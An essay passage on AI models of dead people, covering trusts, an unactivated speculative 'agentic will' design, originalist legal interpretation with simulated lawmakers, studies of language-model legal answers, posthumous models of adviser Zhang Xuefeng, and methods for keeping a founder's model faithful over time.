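Trustees who consulted a model would still have to make the decision themselves. In *Turner v Turner*, an English case from 1983, trustees had signed whatever documents the settlor put in front of them without understanding that they had a choice. The court set aside what they had done because they had never exercised their discretion. Trustees who simply adopted a model's answers would be open to the same challenge.

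Annino, who has advised wealthy families on trusts for more than forty years, imagines a family council asking its model what grandmother would have done, then falling silent when it answers. For Annino, the important issue is "whether anyone feels free to disagree". Trustees could reduce the pressure to agree by writing down their own provisional decision and reasons before they consult the model. The trustees of the newspaper fund would then at least know whether the model had changed their minds.

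Making the model a trustee is much harder to defend. A trustee legally owns the trust property, owes duties to the beneficiaries, and must compensate them if it breaches those duties. Software can't own anything or pay compensation, so someone else would have to hold the property and carry out the model's instructions. A settlor might try to get the same result by requiring human trustees to obey the model, or by giving the model a protector's veto over their decisions. The beneficiaries then couldn't sue or persuade the decision-maker, and probably nobody would accept responsibility for a bad decision.

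### The Afterlife Delegation Protocol

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, imagine removing the trustees. A living person signs an "agentic will". Once others have verified the death, an AI agent receives the money and memories the person set aside for it and carries out the will indefinitely. No relative, court or company can override it. The project is speculative design, which studies a possible technology by building a convincing mock-up. Visitors to a working website draft such wills and rehearse them in simulation, but the researchers never activate any.

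An AI interviewer helps people draft the will over several sessions. It asks what the agent may do, say, spend and refuse in its fortieth year, and follows up on contradictions, such as forbidding the agent to spend money while giving it duties that cost money. A simulated agent then faces situations such as a grieving relative or an unforeseen request, and the person can revise the will to fix whatever went wrong. This might help even someone who wanted only an ordinary trust, because it shows them where their aims conflict while they can still choose between them.

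Hu and Long report four early observations, which illustrate what people ask for but not how common each request is:

- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones, because "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- A participant from a background of Chinese ancestor veneration wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren each year at the Qingming festival. The grandchildren would send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it could spend on its own upkeep.
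- Some Buddhist participants felt a conflict between an agent that never stops and a doctrine of letting go. They resolved it by having the agent keep doing good deeds on behalf of their future lives.
- Christian participants wanted an agent that would speak about them but never as them. One asked whether its continued giving could atone for past wrongs.

Most of these wishes would do little harm for a few years. But an agent would keep carrying them out long after everyone who cared about them had died, using money that nobody living could redirect.

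Hu and Long are uneasy about this. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and readers have *The Trial* because Brod refused. "A faithful agent would have lit the fire," they write. They describe the trustee's judgment, the court's powers and Brod's disobedience as a safety valve that let the living adapt the instructions of the dead. In 1924, a perfectly accurate model of Kafka might well have predicted that he wanted the manuscripts burned.

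Their design does let the person who signs the will choose a way to end the agent, such as a vote by descendants or a ruling by a court. A workable method brings back the living decision-makers that the design was meant to remove, but if nobody can use the method, later generations can't stop the agent even if it begins to harm them.

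## Dead lawmakers and the meaning of their laws

In November 2010 the US Supreme Court heard argument about a California law that barred shops from selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia told the state's lawyer that Americans had always understood the First Amendment's protection of speech to exclude obscenity, but never portrayals of violence. According to the official transcript of *Schwarzenegger v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2010), Justice Samuel Alito then suggested that Scalia wanted to know "what James Madison thought about video games", and added, "Did he enjoy them?" Scalia replied that he wanted to know what Madison thought about violence, and whether anybody at the time thought that speech about violence was an exception.

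The Constitutional Accountability Center, a progressive legal group, liked the joke as an attack on judges who try to guess what Madison would have done about modern technology. Madison drafted the First Amendment, which the states ratified in 1791. A perfect person model of him with a snapshot date of that year could answer both justices.

The Court ruled against California in 2011 by seven votes to two (York University, *What would Madison think of video games?*, 2011), and Scalia wrote its opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas, who also looks to the founding era, dissented. He thought parents then had so much authority that freedom of speech could not include a right to speak to children without going through their parents. The model's answers might have supported Scalia if the questions were about violence and Thomas if they were about children. Even if those answers were accurate, the justices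 would still have had to decide which question mattered.

### What a judge might be looking for

Original intent is what the people who made a law meant to say or achieve by it. Madison wrote the first draft, so his simulated answer would be evidence of that intent, but only of one contribution among many, because Congress reworked his draft and the state legislatures ratified the result.

Original expected application is how people at the time expected a law to apply in particular cases. The model would give direct evidence of what one person expected, but most originalists now deny that such expectations bind anyone. California's lawyer relied on them when he told the justices he knew of no historical evidence that the founders meant to protect video-game retailers. By that test, the First Amendment wouldn't protect films or radio either. In a more troubling example from Loyd's *The Equity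 of a Statute* (1909), the House of Lords had recently held that women graduates could not vote as members of a university council, although the law used the word "person". A model of almost any politician who had voted for that law would have given the same answer, which is a good reason not to let lawmakers' expectations settle what a word means.

Most originalists now prefer original public meaning, which is what the words conveyed to a competent reader when they were adopted. Manning (2015) describes textualists, who take a similar approach to statutes, as asking how a reasonable person would read the text. Madison's answer is weak evidence of that meaning. He was only one of many readers, and an unusual one, because he remembered the earlier drafts and knew what he had hoped to get.

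Judges have disagreed about how far to trust a drafter. Loyd tells of a medieval chief justice, Hengham, who told counsel that he understood a statute better than they did because he had drawn it up. Six centuries later, Lord Halsbury thought the drafter was the worst person to interpret a statute, because he tends to confuse what he meant to do with the effect of the words he used. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum suggests a numerical threshold for public meaning. As Coan and Surden (2025) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, a meaning counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Madison's answer would be only one of the hundreds needed for such a survey.

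A judge who reads a law purposively starts from the problem that lawmakers wanted to solve and prefers the interpretation that helps solve it. Madison's fears about a government that could punish speech are good evidence of the amendment's purpose. His verdict on a particular game is weaker evidence, because applying that purpose is the judge's job. In an influential American version of this approach, which Henry Hart and Albert Sacks set out in teaching materials in 1958, judges should presume that legislators are reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes. An accurate model of a real legislator, with his grudges and debts to donors, could be a poor guide to what such reasonable legislators would intend.

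Madison would probably have refused the role. In 1796 he told the House of Representatives that the views of the Constitution's framers could never be the "oracular guide" to its meaning, because their text had no force until the people ratified it through the state conventions. He also changed his mind about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. In 1791 he argued that Congress had no power to charter one, but in 1816, as president, he signed a bill that did so, because he thought years of practice and public acceptance had settled the question. Perfect models of Madison in 1791 and in 1816 would therefore give different answers about the bank, and the later answer would depend on what other people had done in the meantime.

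### Asking the absent lawmaker

Long before AI models existed, judges interpreted statutes by imagining what the lawmaker would say. Loyd quotes the Elizabethan lawyer Edmund Plowden, who advised anyone reading a statute "to suppose that the law-maker is present", ask him the question, and give the answer he would have given.

Plowden was commenting on a case about a widow who had remarried and transferred some land. Her son by her first husband claimed she had forfeited it under an act of Parliament, and the words of the act covered her. But Parliament had wanted to stop widows from using land that came from their husbands to disinherit their husbands' heirs, and this land had been hers to begin with. The court held that she had not forfeited the land.

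In the twentieth century the American judge Learned Hand urged judges to imagine how earlier legislators had solved a problem in its original setting, and then to apply their purposes to the new case. Richard Posner, also a judge, defended this method in the 1980s, calling it imaginative reconstruction. He compared a judge to an officer whose platoon runs into an unexpected enemy pillbox. The officer radios his commander to ask whether to attack it or go around, and hears "Go" before the radio fails. He can't tell which order the commander was giving, but it would be a mistake to wait until the radio is repaired, so he has to work out what the commander would have wanted.

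A person model would be the most literal form of this method, because it would supply the missing half of the message. But the older forms didn't always try to work out what the real lawmaker would have said. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit under the will of the grandfather he had poisoned, although the state's law on wills made no exception for murderers. The court quoted a later version of Plowden's advice, in which the judge imagines the answer of a lawmaker who is "an upright and reasonable man". A faithful model of a real lawmaker would sometimes give foolish or corrupt answers, which this imagined lawmaker never does.

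Judges came to distrust the method. Loyd quotes Lord Tenterden, a nineteenth-century English judge, who thought it safer to follow the plain words even where the legislature might have covered other cases if it had thought of them. Loyd doubts that courts gave the method up, and cites the US Supreme Court's 1892 decision about the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York. An 1885 act forbade bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The church had hired an English minister, and the Court held that Congress had not meant to keep him out.

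A simulated sponsor of the act would probably have said the same. But Congress had listed exceptions, including actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, and ministers were not among them.

### Only the words went to a vote

A bill becomes federal law when both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when both houses override a veto. Members vote on the text rather than on what its sponsor wanted, and its wording often reflects concessions the sponsor had to make.

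In 1789 Madison proposed an amendment to stop the states from violating freedom of the press, and he called it the most valuable on his list. The House passed it, but the Senate rejected it. If a court in 1800 had asked a perfect model of Madison whether states should be free to censor newspapers, the model's answer would have been no, and a court that followed it would have put into effect an amendment the Senate had rejected.

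Madison may also have been the wrong person to ask about video games. The First Amendment originally limited only the federal government. It limits states such as California through the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, thirty-two years after Madison's death. Some originalists therefore think that what people understood by freedom of speech in 1868 should govern cases about state laws.

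### One mind or many

Max Radin, a law professor, argued in 1930 that a legislature has no intention for a judge to discover. Several hundred people vote on a bill, and the chance that they all have the same situations in mind is tiny. An AI developer with enough money could try to avoid this problem by modelling every member and counting the models' answers.

Suppose a three-member town council passed a bylaw in 1925 that reads, "No person shall drive a vehicle in the park." A delivery robot now crosses the park while an operator in an office watches it on a screen. The town has perfect models of all three councillors and asks each model whether the robot is a vehicle and whether anyone is driving it. The bylaw applies only if the answer to both questions is yes.

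| Councillor | Is it a vehicle? | Is anyone driving it? | Does the bylaw apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's views contradict each other. Two of the three think the robot is a vehicle and two think somebody is driving it, which together would mean the bylaw applies, yet two think it doesn't. A court that counts the councillors' verdicts will let the robot through, while a court that counts their answers to the two questions will stop it. Because the models are already perfect, the town can't find the right way to count by improving them.

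The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle had a related problem in mind when he wrote in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it". Suppose the town asks the models what the council would have done about robots if it had thought of them, and they rank three policies from best to worst:

- Adams: ban them, license them, allow them freely
- Baker: license them, allow them freely, ban them
- Clark: allow them freely, ban them, license them

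On a council of three, Adams and Clark prefer a ban to licences, Adams and Baker prefer licences to free entry, and Baker and Clark prefer free entry to a ban. Each policy therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the council first chose between a ban and licences, and then between the winner and free entry, free entry would win. If it started with licences against free entry, the ban would win at the end. The council's decision would have depended on who set the order of the votes, so a model of the council has to include that too.

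Some defenders of legislative intent answer that members leave the details of a bill to a committee, so voting for the bill also means accepting the committee's explanation of it. The legal philosopher Richard Ekins argues that legislators can share an intention much as people with a joint plan do, because they jointly adopt one proposal for reasons open to all of them, whatever each privately hopes it will achieve.

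Nourse (2016), in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, dismisses the objection as "cheap intent skepticism". Groups like Congress plainly act and make decisions. For Nourse, looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions, and the evidence is the legislative context, "not imagined minds".

These answers may well justify appeals to legislative intent, but they give very little support to models of individual people. They have the judge consult public events, such as what a committee reported, which amendments failed, and what the rules allowed members to change at each stage, whereas a simulated senator is an imagined mind. The simulation might still help with research by suggesting which dispute an obscure phrase refers to, so that somebody can check.

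Judges of other schools would have little more use for a model of a dead lawmaker than textualists would. Manning points out that legal realists, pragmatists and followers of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin also assume that, in a hard case, nobody can reasonably expect to find out what Congress decided about the disputed point.

### How general was the intention?

Even if one lawmaker had made the law alone and an AI model of him never erred, a judge would still have to decide how broadly to describe what he intended. School segregation is the most famous test case.

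Under the Fourteenth Amendment, no state may deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that states violate this guarantee when they segregate public schools by race. The justices had asked the lawyers to address what the amendment's framers thought it would do to schools, but found the historical evidence inconclusive. A perfect model of a senator who voted for the amendment seems like the kind of evidence they lacked.

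Take a typical Republican senator of 1866, and suppose that the justices put three questions to his model:

1. Will the amendment close the separate schools for black children? He would very probably say no. Congress was allowing segregated schools in Washington at the time. James Wilson, who managed a closely related civil rights bill in the House, assured members that it did not mean children must attend the same schools.
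2. Will it give black citizens the same basic legal rights as white citizens, such as the right to make contracts, own property and sue? He would say yes. Whether education belonged among those rights was much less clear, partly because the South had hardly any public schools.
3. Will it forbid laws that treat one race as a lower caste? He would say yes again. Jacob Howard, who introduced the amendment in the Senate, said that it would abolish "class legislation" and end the injustice of subjecting one caste to a code that didn't apply to another.

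All three answers are faithful, and the senator doesn't contradict himself, because he doesn't believe separate schools create a caste. A judge who relies on the first answer will uphold segregation, while one who relies on the third and has seen what segregation did over the next eighty years will strike it down. The first answer is the senator's snapshot verdict, in the sense used earlier for the newspaper publisher, and the ruling in *Brown* applies his values to facts he didn't know or didn't want to see.

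Historians and lawyers still argue about whether the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment expected it to end school segregation. Alexander Bickel, who had researched the question as a clerk at the Supreme Court, concluded in 1955 that they had not, but that they had chosen words broad enough to let a later generation end it. Michael McConnell argued forty years later that their expectation was less clear than people assumed, because majorities in both houses of Congress voted in the early 1870s for measures to desegregate schools, and supporters of those measures said the amendment required it. Michael Klarman replied that votes in the 1870s are poor evidence of what people understood when they adopted the amendment. A perfect model of the framers could settle the dispute between McConnell and Klarman, but people would still have to decide whether the framers' expectations should matter.

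The best reply to the problem of generality is that the law's wording fixes the level of generality. A president must be at least thirty-five years old, and nobody reads that as a general principle about maturity. "Equal protection" is a general phrase, and the drafters could have written a list if they had wanted one. Dworkin gave the example of a father who tells his children to treat people fairly. The father wants them to be fair, not to copy the examples of fairness he had in mind, and he can admit that some of those examples were wrong. This argument seems right about *Brown*, but it requires setting aside the lawmaker's own examples, which are mostly what a person model produces.

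One could ask the senator's model how general he meant to be. He may never have thought about it, in which case the answer would come from the base model. If he had, his view would be one among many in Congress and the state legislatures, and the problem of counting them would return.

### The dead hand in a constitution

Even a judge who recovered the original meaning exactly would face the dead-hand objection, which is that nobody now alive agreed to it. Enslaved people and almost all women had no vote when the states ratified the Constitution. Jefferson argued against one generation binding the next, by constitutions as well as by debts. Legal rules limit how long a private trust can last and let a court redirect one, but no similar rules apply to a constitution, which stays in force until somebody amends or replaces it.

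People who put up with a rule they can't realistically change haven't necessarily agreed to it. This is why the usual argument that the living consent to a constitution by not amending it is not very convincing in the United States. An amendment there normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then the approval of three-quarters of the states, which is 38 of 50. Any thirteen states can block one, and the thirteen smallest have less than 5% of the country's population between them.

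A stronger answer is that almost all law comes from the past. Most people live under statutes passed before they could vote, and a judge who set the Constitution aside because of its age would also set aside the document that gives judges their power. This shows that the living need some inherited rules, but not that they must read those rules as the first readers did.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend originalism because of the results they think it produces. They argue that rules that must win a supermajority tend to be good, because passing them takes support from people with very different interests, and that judges keep those benefits only if they enforce the meaning people voted for. They accept that the exclusion of black Americans and women was a serious defect in the process, and think that later amendments corrected much of it.

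Other scholars say that the Constitution binds people today because they accept it as law, whatever happened in 1788. On this view, its authority doesn't depend on the dead, but it is unclear what the living have accepted. Many Americans who would never give up *Brown v. Board of Education* have no opinion about originalism.

As with Barnes's trust, a perfect model of Madison would strengthen the dead-hand objection, because its answers would also settle cases that his text left open. Originalists often concede that the original meaning doesn't resolve such cases, and leave them to elected legislatures or to judges using other methods.

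### What happened when scholars asked language models

Scholars testing language models on legal questions have mostly asked general models what a text means, rather than asking them to speak as one dead lawmaker. Both uses involve the same software and many of the same choices for users.

Coan and Surden gave two leading models of 2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb are unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule a precedent that let universities consider race in admissions. Each model had to write an opinion as a justice, under four different instructions. The first named no method of interpretation, and the second asked for a liberal justice who adapts the Constitution to the times. The third asked for an originalist in a single phrase.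 The last also asked for an originalist but explained that original meaning is often uncertain, set Solum's 75% threshold, and let the justice use precedent and moral reasoning wherever the evidence fell short of it. The two models gave the same answers throughout:

| Instruction | Are all early abortion bans unconstitutional? | Overrule the admissions precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
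| Liberal, adapting to the times | Yes | No |
| Originalist, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalist, long description | Yes | Yes |

(In their discussion, Coan and Surden describe the models as keeping precedent on both questions under the long description, which doesn't match the last entry.)

On abortion, two descriptions of the same theory produced opposite rulings, and many originalist scholars would accept either description. The short originalist answer on admissions is also suspicious, because both models ruled against affirmative action even though Coan and Surden report a fairly strong consensus among academics that it is consistent with the original public meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. Coan and Surden suggest that the models may have picked up the link between originalism and conservative politics from their training text. If so, the models were imitating today's originalist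 judges instead of looking for what readers in 1868 understood. A model of a dead senator could easily make the same sort of mistake by giving his modern admirers' views.

Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments and asked them to reconsider. The models reversed their answers in all eight cases. The test was small, and newer models may change their answers less readily. But the real Madison would have resisted these arguments, since he had heard most of them in Philadelphia. Anyone who consults a model of him should first check that it resists them too.

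Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment". If judges remove a value judgment from one stage of a decision, it reappears at another. With a model of Madison, the judgment would move to whoever chose the snapshot date, worded the question, and decided whether to ask about violence or about children.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) repeated some of the best-known experiments in this field. In one, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used a language model to interpret a prenuptial agreement. What the wife would receive depended on how long the marriage had lasted when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage" was filed. She had filed once, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman's model gave "second" a probability of about 95% and "first"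 less than 1%. A later model from the same company rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second".

The later model's preference also depended on grammar. When its answer began with "the" followed directly by "first" or "second", "first" was twice as likely as "second". When its answer began with "the date of the", "second" was five times as likely as "first". Given the two options as a multiple-choice question, it nearly always picked whichever was listed first.

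Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", which mattered to an insurance claim. ChatGPT's answer was yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same questions to a version of ChatGPT and got the answer no. The answer depended heavily on how the program happened to word its definition of landscaping just beforehand. If the definition's list of examples ended with "other features", the program was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to leave it out.

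These models are several generations old, and current ones are usually steadier. Grimmelman and colleagues call this unsteadiness the reliability gap. They also describe an epistemic gap, which better engineering may not close, because a method can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. They compare this to a careful survey asking people who buy breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. The results could be perfectly repeatable, but they would show what those people believe about the sun rather than its temperature.

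The epistemic gap matters for any attempt to recover public meaning with software. A base model trained only on text from before 1791 would be a better tool than a model of Madison, because it would learn from many writers. But it would learn which words tended to follow which in the documents that survive. Easterbrook (1994), in *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation*, points out that words take their meanings from context, including the problems their writers were addressing and the community that hears them. A historian would have to establish by other means what a farmer at a state convention understood by a phrase before anyone could check the model against it.

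Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, is far more enthusiastic. He imagines a new country whose legislators write the laws and whose only judge is a language model called Judge.AI. A citizen can type in what she plans to do, and the model will tell her whether it is legal. If the state later prosecutes her, the model is bound to give the same answer. Kieffaber argues that the only real aim of textualism is predictability, so a textualist who dislikes this country isn't a textualist. (As Grimmelman and colleagues note, he has a financial interest in a company that sells an AI arbitrator.)

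Kieffaber skips over both gaps by assuming that Judge.AI is neutral and interprets words with perfect accuracy. One of his reasons for preferring text to intention is that citizens can read words before they act but can't read the collective mind of a government. A public model of Madison would seem to remove that difficulty, since anyone could question it in advance, but its answers could be predictable without being faithful to him. If its builders froze the model and it misrepresented Madison in the same way every time, it would be as predictable as an accurate one, and citizens would be planning their lives around opinions that he never held and no legislature passed.

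## Keeping a founder's model faithful over time

Panasonic hopes to develop its model of Konosuke Matsushita until it can help make business decisions. A company that relied on such a model might consult it for decades. In that time, an accurate model could become inaccurate because markets and laws changed, because engineers replaced the base model, or because Matsushita's own views would have changed had he lived.

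### An adviser brought back in sixteen days

Zhang Xuefeng advised Chinese families on which universities and subjects to choose. He died of sudden cardiac arrest on 24 March 2026, aged 41 (Zou, 2026, *Zhang Xuefeng, exam tutor turned influencer, dies at 41*). He had more than 30 million online followers (Zoey Zhang, *Once a poor village boy, famous China educational guru Zhang Xuefeng dies*).

Chinese students choose universities and subjects after the national entrance exam, which about 12.9 million people took this year. Families paid heavily for help, with packages associated with Zhang's service listed at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan (roughly $1,700 and $2,500) in a 2024 news report. He gave blunt public advice, telling humanities students to put location ahead of the university and telling people not to study journalism, according to DoNews' trade column *AI大模型，疯抢“张雪峰们”的生意* (2026).

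Within weeks of his death, independent developers released person models of him without his involvement. Some were "skills", files of instructions and reference material that a user loads into an AI agent. Vibe Index's *zhangxuefeng-perspective* (2026) is a catalogue entry for one of them, dated 9 April, sixteen days after he died. Its developer condensed five books, more than fifteen interviews and eleven of Zhang's important decisions into five "mental models" and eight rules of thumb. The entry shows 10,945 installations. Other developers fine-tuned models on transcripts of his broadcasts.

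*His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how people discussed these models on the social network Xiaohongshu. Six searches returned 472 different posts, of which 115 were directly about models of Zhang. The researchers read those posts and 917 comments on them, and grouped them by theme. The study records the arguments people made but can't show how common each opinion was, partly because seven posts attracted 591 of the 773 top-level comments.

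One post from July describes a family that used such a model. The student's older sibling wrote that the family knew little about admissions and had few contacts in the relevant industries. The sibling bought the current year's admissions plans and three years of past records, which came to nearly 600 scanned pages. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extracted course codes, fees and past admission scores from them, then drew up lists of courses based on different priorities.

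The Zhang skill's method for choosing among these courses was to weigh the fees and the consequences of a wrong choice, look at what happens to ordinary graduates, and work backward from the jobs they could get. The family then considered the student's interests, strengths and ability to cope with the physical demands of various jobs. They found courses they hadn't thought of, in areas such as supply chains and media operations. The sibling found errors in the extracted data and told readers to check the details. The student made the final choice, and the post doesn't include an admissions result.

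This is a fairly good way to use a person model. The facts came from official documents that the family could check, and Zhang's rules guided the comparison. It is less clear how much the rules changed the outcome, since a good base model might also have produced the advice to consider fees and jobs. Another user complained that the system just repeated the user's own preference in Zhang's style. If that happens, a family that already favored accounting could mistake its own opinion for expert confirmation.

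### Left alone or updated

Admissions advice goes out of date quickly. In *AI还无法复制张雪峰* ("AI still can't copy Zhang Xuefeng"), the journalist Hu Puxin (2026) counts about 3,000 universities and more than 2,000 subjects. Hundreds of thousands of entries in the admissions plans change each year, and every province has its own rules. One commenter in the Xiaohongshu study expected a model of Zhang to be obsolete within "one or two years". Another said that Zhang himself would have lost his value too if he had only repeated last year's advice.

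As a remedy, a developer who had fine-tuned a model on Zhang's broadcasts proposed collecting other people's experiences and opinions, rewriting them in Zhang's style, and training the model further on the result. A family that asked this model about nursing degrees might then get a stranger's opinion in Zhang's voice, with no way to know it wasn't his.

Shi and DiFranzo see a dilemma in updating the model. Without updates, its advice goes out of date, but whoever updates it shapes the advice given under Zhang's name with their own judgment. A living adviser can explain why he changed a recommendation. After he dies, somebody else has to explain any later change, and others may dispute that person's right to speak for him.

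The builder can avoid part of the dilemma by separating Zhang's conclusions from his reasons. He probably reached the conclusion "Don't study journalism" by working backward from the jobs that ordinary graduates get. If newspapers began hiring in large numbers, the same reasoning would favor journalism, and whoever updates the model would only have to supply the employment figures. Adding a correct admission score doesn't attribute anyone else's opinion to Zhang. The family in the July post updated the facts in roughly this way and left his rules unchanged.

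But many of the facts that matter most are forecasts. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will look for work in 2031, and no official record shows how many programmers employers will want then. Two honest updaters could add different forecasts, leading the model to recommend computer science in one case and electrical engineering in the other. Zhang would have formed his own view, partly from institutional contacts and experience that, as one commenter pointed out, may never have entered a public archive. His archive might also not show whether he would have kept working backward from jobs if degrees had become much less closely tied to them.

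An operator can at least label the source of each part of an answer. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a service offering reviewed advice should show, beside each recommendation, the admissions year it relies on, the person who reviewed it and any unresolved problems. A change to the records or the base model would trigger another review. In a founder's model, a label might read "rule from a 1965 speech; market forecast from the strategy department, 2026". Directors could then reject the forecast without thinking they were rejecting the founder. Labeling and reviewing take regular work by people who know the subject, and a commenter on the Zhang models asked who would do it without pay.

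### When the base model changes

AI companies release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, so the base model under a founder's model may change many times. The founder's company can use a description, a set of rules or an archive for retrieval with almost any new base model, because they are text. Fine-tuned weights generally don't carry over, so the company would have to fine-tune each new model on the archive.

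The answers may change even when the text stays the same. The rules in a Zhang skill don't fix how much fees should count against ordinary graduates' prospects, so that weighting depends on the base model. One user in the Xiaohongshu study got answers unlike the published demonstration, blamed this partly on the base model, and considered paying for a second one.

A small test by reporters from the news agency Xinhua gives some idea of how large such differences can be. In *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？* ("Can you rely on AI to fill in your university choices?"), Li, Zhou and Zhao (2025) gave several AI apps the same request, posing as a student applying that year. Only two of the nine universities in the recommended lists overlapped. The apps weren't imitating anyone, and they may have used different data as well as different models, so the test can't isolate the effect of the base model. But it shows that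 a user who switches systems may get very different advice.

A new base model can also make a person model more accurate, as it did in the interview study by Park and colleagues. A company that never upgrades keeps the old model's mistakes. But when an upgrade changes a verdict, it is hard to tell whether the new model has corrected an error about the founder or added one.

Sometimes a company ends a service without replacing it. *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, announced it would stop letting users talk with customized personas. A woman from Tianjin mourned the "AI husband" she had built and talked to for two years. HereAfter, an American company that let families ask questions and hear answers a relative had recorded while alive, reportedly announced in July 2026 that it was closing. Customers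 had to email the company to get their recordings back, according to TMTPost's *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意*.

HereAfter's answers are recordings, so its customers can keep all of them. The owner of a generated persona can save its instructions and old conversations, but can't get new answers from the same system unless someone keeps it running.

### Holding the values constant

Fixed written principles are the simplest protection. A founder could write, or at least approve, a page of rules in order of priority, and the company could give that page unchanged to every new base model. Anyone can read the page, but models might interpret it differently. Given the rule "Never sacrifice quality for growth", one model might oppose a cheaper supplier and another might accept it after extra inspections. The founder can reduce the ambiguity by adding cases he has decided, including some in which he broke one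 rule to keep another.

A company can also keep a set of regression questions with stored answers. In programming, a regression is something that worked until a change broke it, and programmers catch regressions by rerunning a fixed set of tests after every update. Here, when engineers replace the base model, they would ask the new one every question and examine each answer that changed.

The stored answers should come from the founder. If they come from the previous model, the test shows only that the new model resembles the old one, and small differences can accumulate. Suppose each replacement reverses a random 5% of the model's yes-or-no verdicts. Every new model agrees with its predecessor 95% of the time, but after ten replacements, agreement with the original model falls to about 67%, because only a few of the later reversals undo earlier ones. Testing each new model against the same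 set of the founder's answers would reveal the decline.

A model that passes the test may still have changed. If none of 200 answers changes, the true rate of change on similar questions could be as high as about 1.5%, by a standard statistical rule. On questions unlike those 200, it could be far higher. As with sealed answers, the questions are no longer a fair test if engineers adjust a model until it passes.

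The strictest option is a frozen model. The company saves the model's weights and the software that runs it, and never changes either. If the hardware also stays the same and randomness is turned off, the same prompt should produce the same answer in 2026 and 2046. Freezing a model requires a base model with downloadable weights, or a contract with the developer to keep an old version running.

By 2046 a frozen model would need a briefing on twenty years of events, and it would reason worse than newer models. One compromise is to use a new model for the work and keep the frozen one as a check. Both get the same briefing, and people examine the cases where the models' answers differ.

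### How much people change

These methods preserve the founder's judgment as it was on the snapshot date, which is what the company needs if it wants to know what he would have said then. How well they show what he would think today depends on how much he would have changed since.

In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published the best-known research on how people estimate their own change. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions with the reports of people a decade older, so both groups described the same ten years of life. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The researchers called this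 the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to believe they had just become the person they would remain.

The study found a similar pattern with money. People would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

If the illusion is real, a founder who approves a permanent model of himself at fifty will tend to overestimate how long it will represent him. But the effect may be smaller than it appears, because the comparison relies partly on memory and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Long-term studies of life satisfaction have found this kind of exaggeration. Quoidbach and colleagues checked remembered personality changes against a survey that had questioned the same Americans twice, about a decade apart, and the amounts matched reasonably well. They had no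 similar check for values.

The other problem is that people may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to become a little more religious or a little less. If someone asks how religious she will be in ten years, her best answer is her present level. A researcher who subtracts her present level from her prediction will record a predicted change of zero, even though the woman expects to change. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked some people directly how much they would change overall and still found a gap, so this problem probably explains only part of the result.

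Studies that question the same people repeatedly avoid the problems of memory and prediction. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed people three times over four years, to test whether changes in their answers lasted. If someone changes her mind between the first and second interviews, her third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the third should be about equally close to both. For most questions, the results fitted settled views better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on prominent public issues and public behavior.

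A frozen model may serve well for a few years on a person's private attitudes, but it is riskier on subjects that a whole society is reconsidering. In Pew Research Center surveys, Americans opposed same-sex marriage by 60% to 31% in 2004 and supported it by 61% to 31% in 2019. Deaths and births can't account for such a large shift in fifteen years, so many people must have changed their minds. A frozen model of someone who opposed it in 2004 would still answer that way, and might well be wrong about what that person would think now.

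Letting a model keep changing doesn't automatically make it more faithful. Its builder can know that the founder would have changed without knowing in which direction, just as the woman can't tell whether she will become more religious. If the builder uses the average shift among people of the founder's age and background, the model becomes more like a typical member of that group, even though founders are often atypical.

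When the builder doesn't know which way the founder's views would have shifted, they can keep the model's verdict and lower its confidence. Suppose a frozen model gives an 80% chance that the founder would have refused a merger, and there is a 20% chance that he would have since reversed his view, whichever it was. The chance that he would refuse today is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After enough time, the forecast would approach 50%, and the model would no longer be worth consulting on that question.

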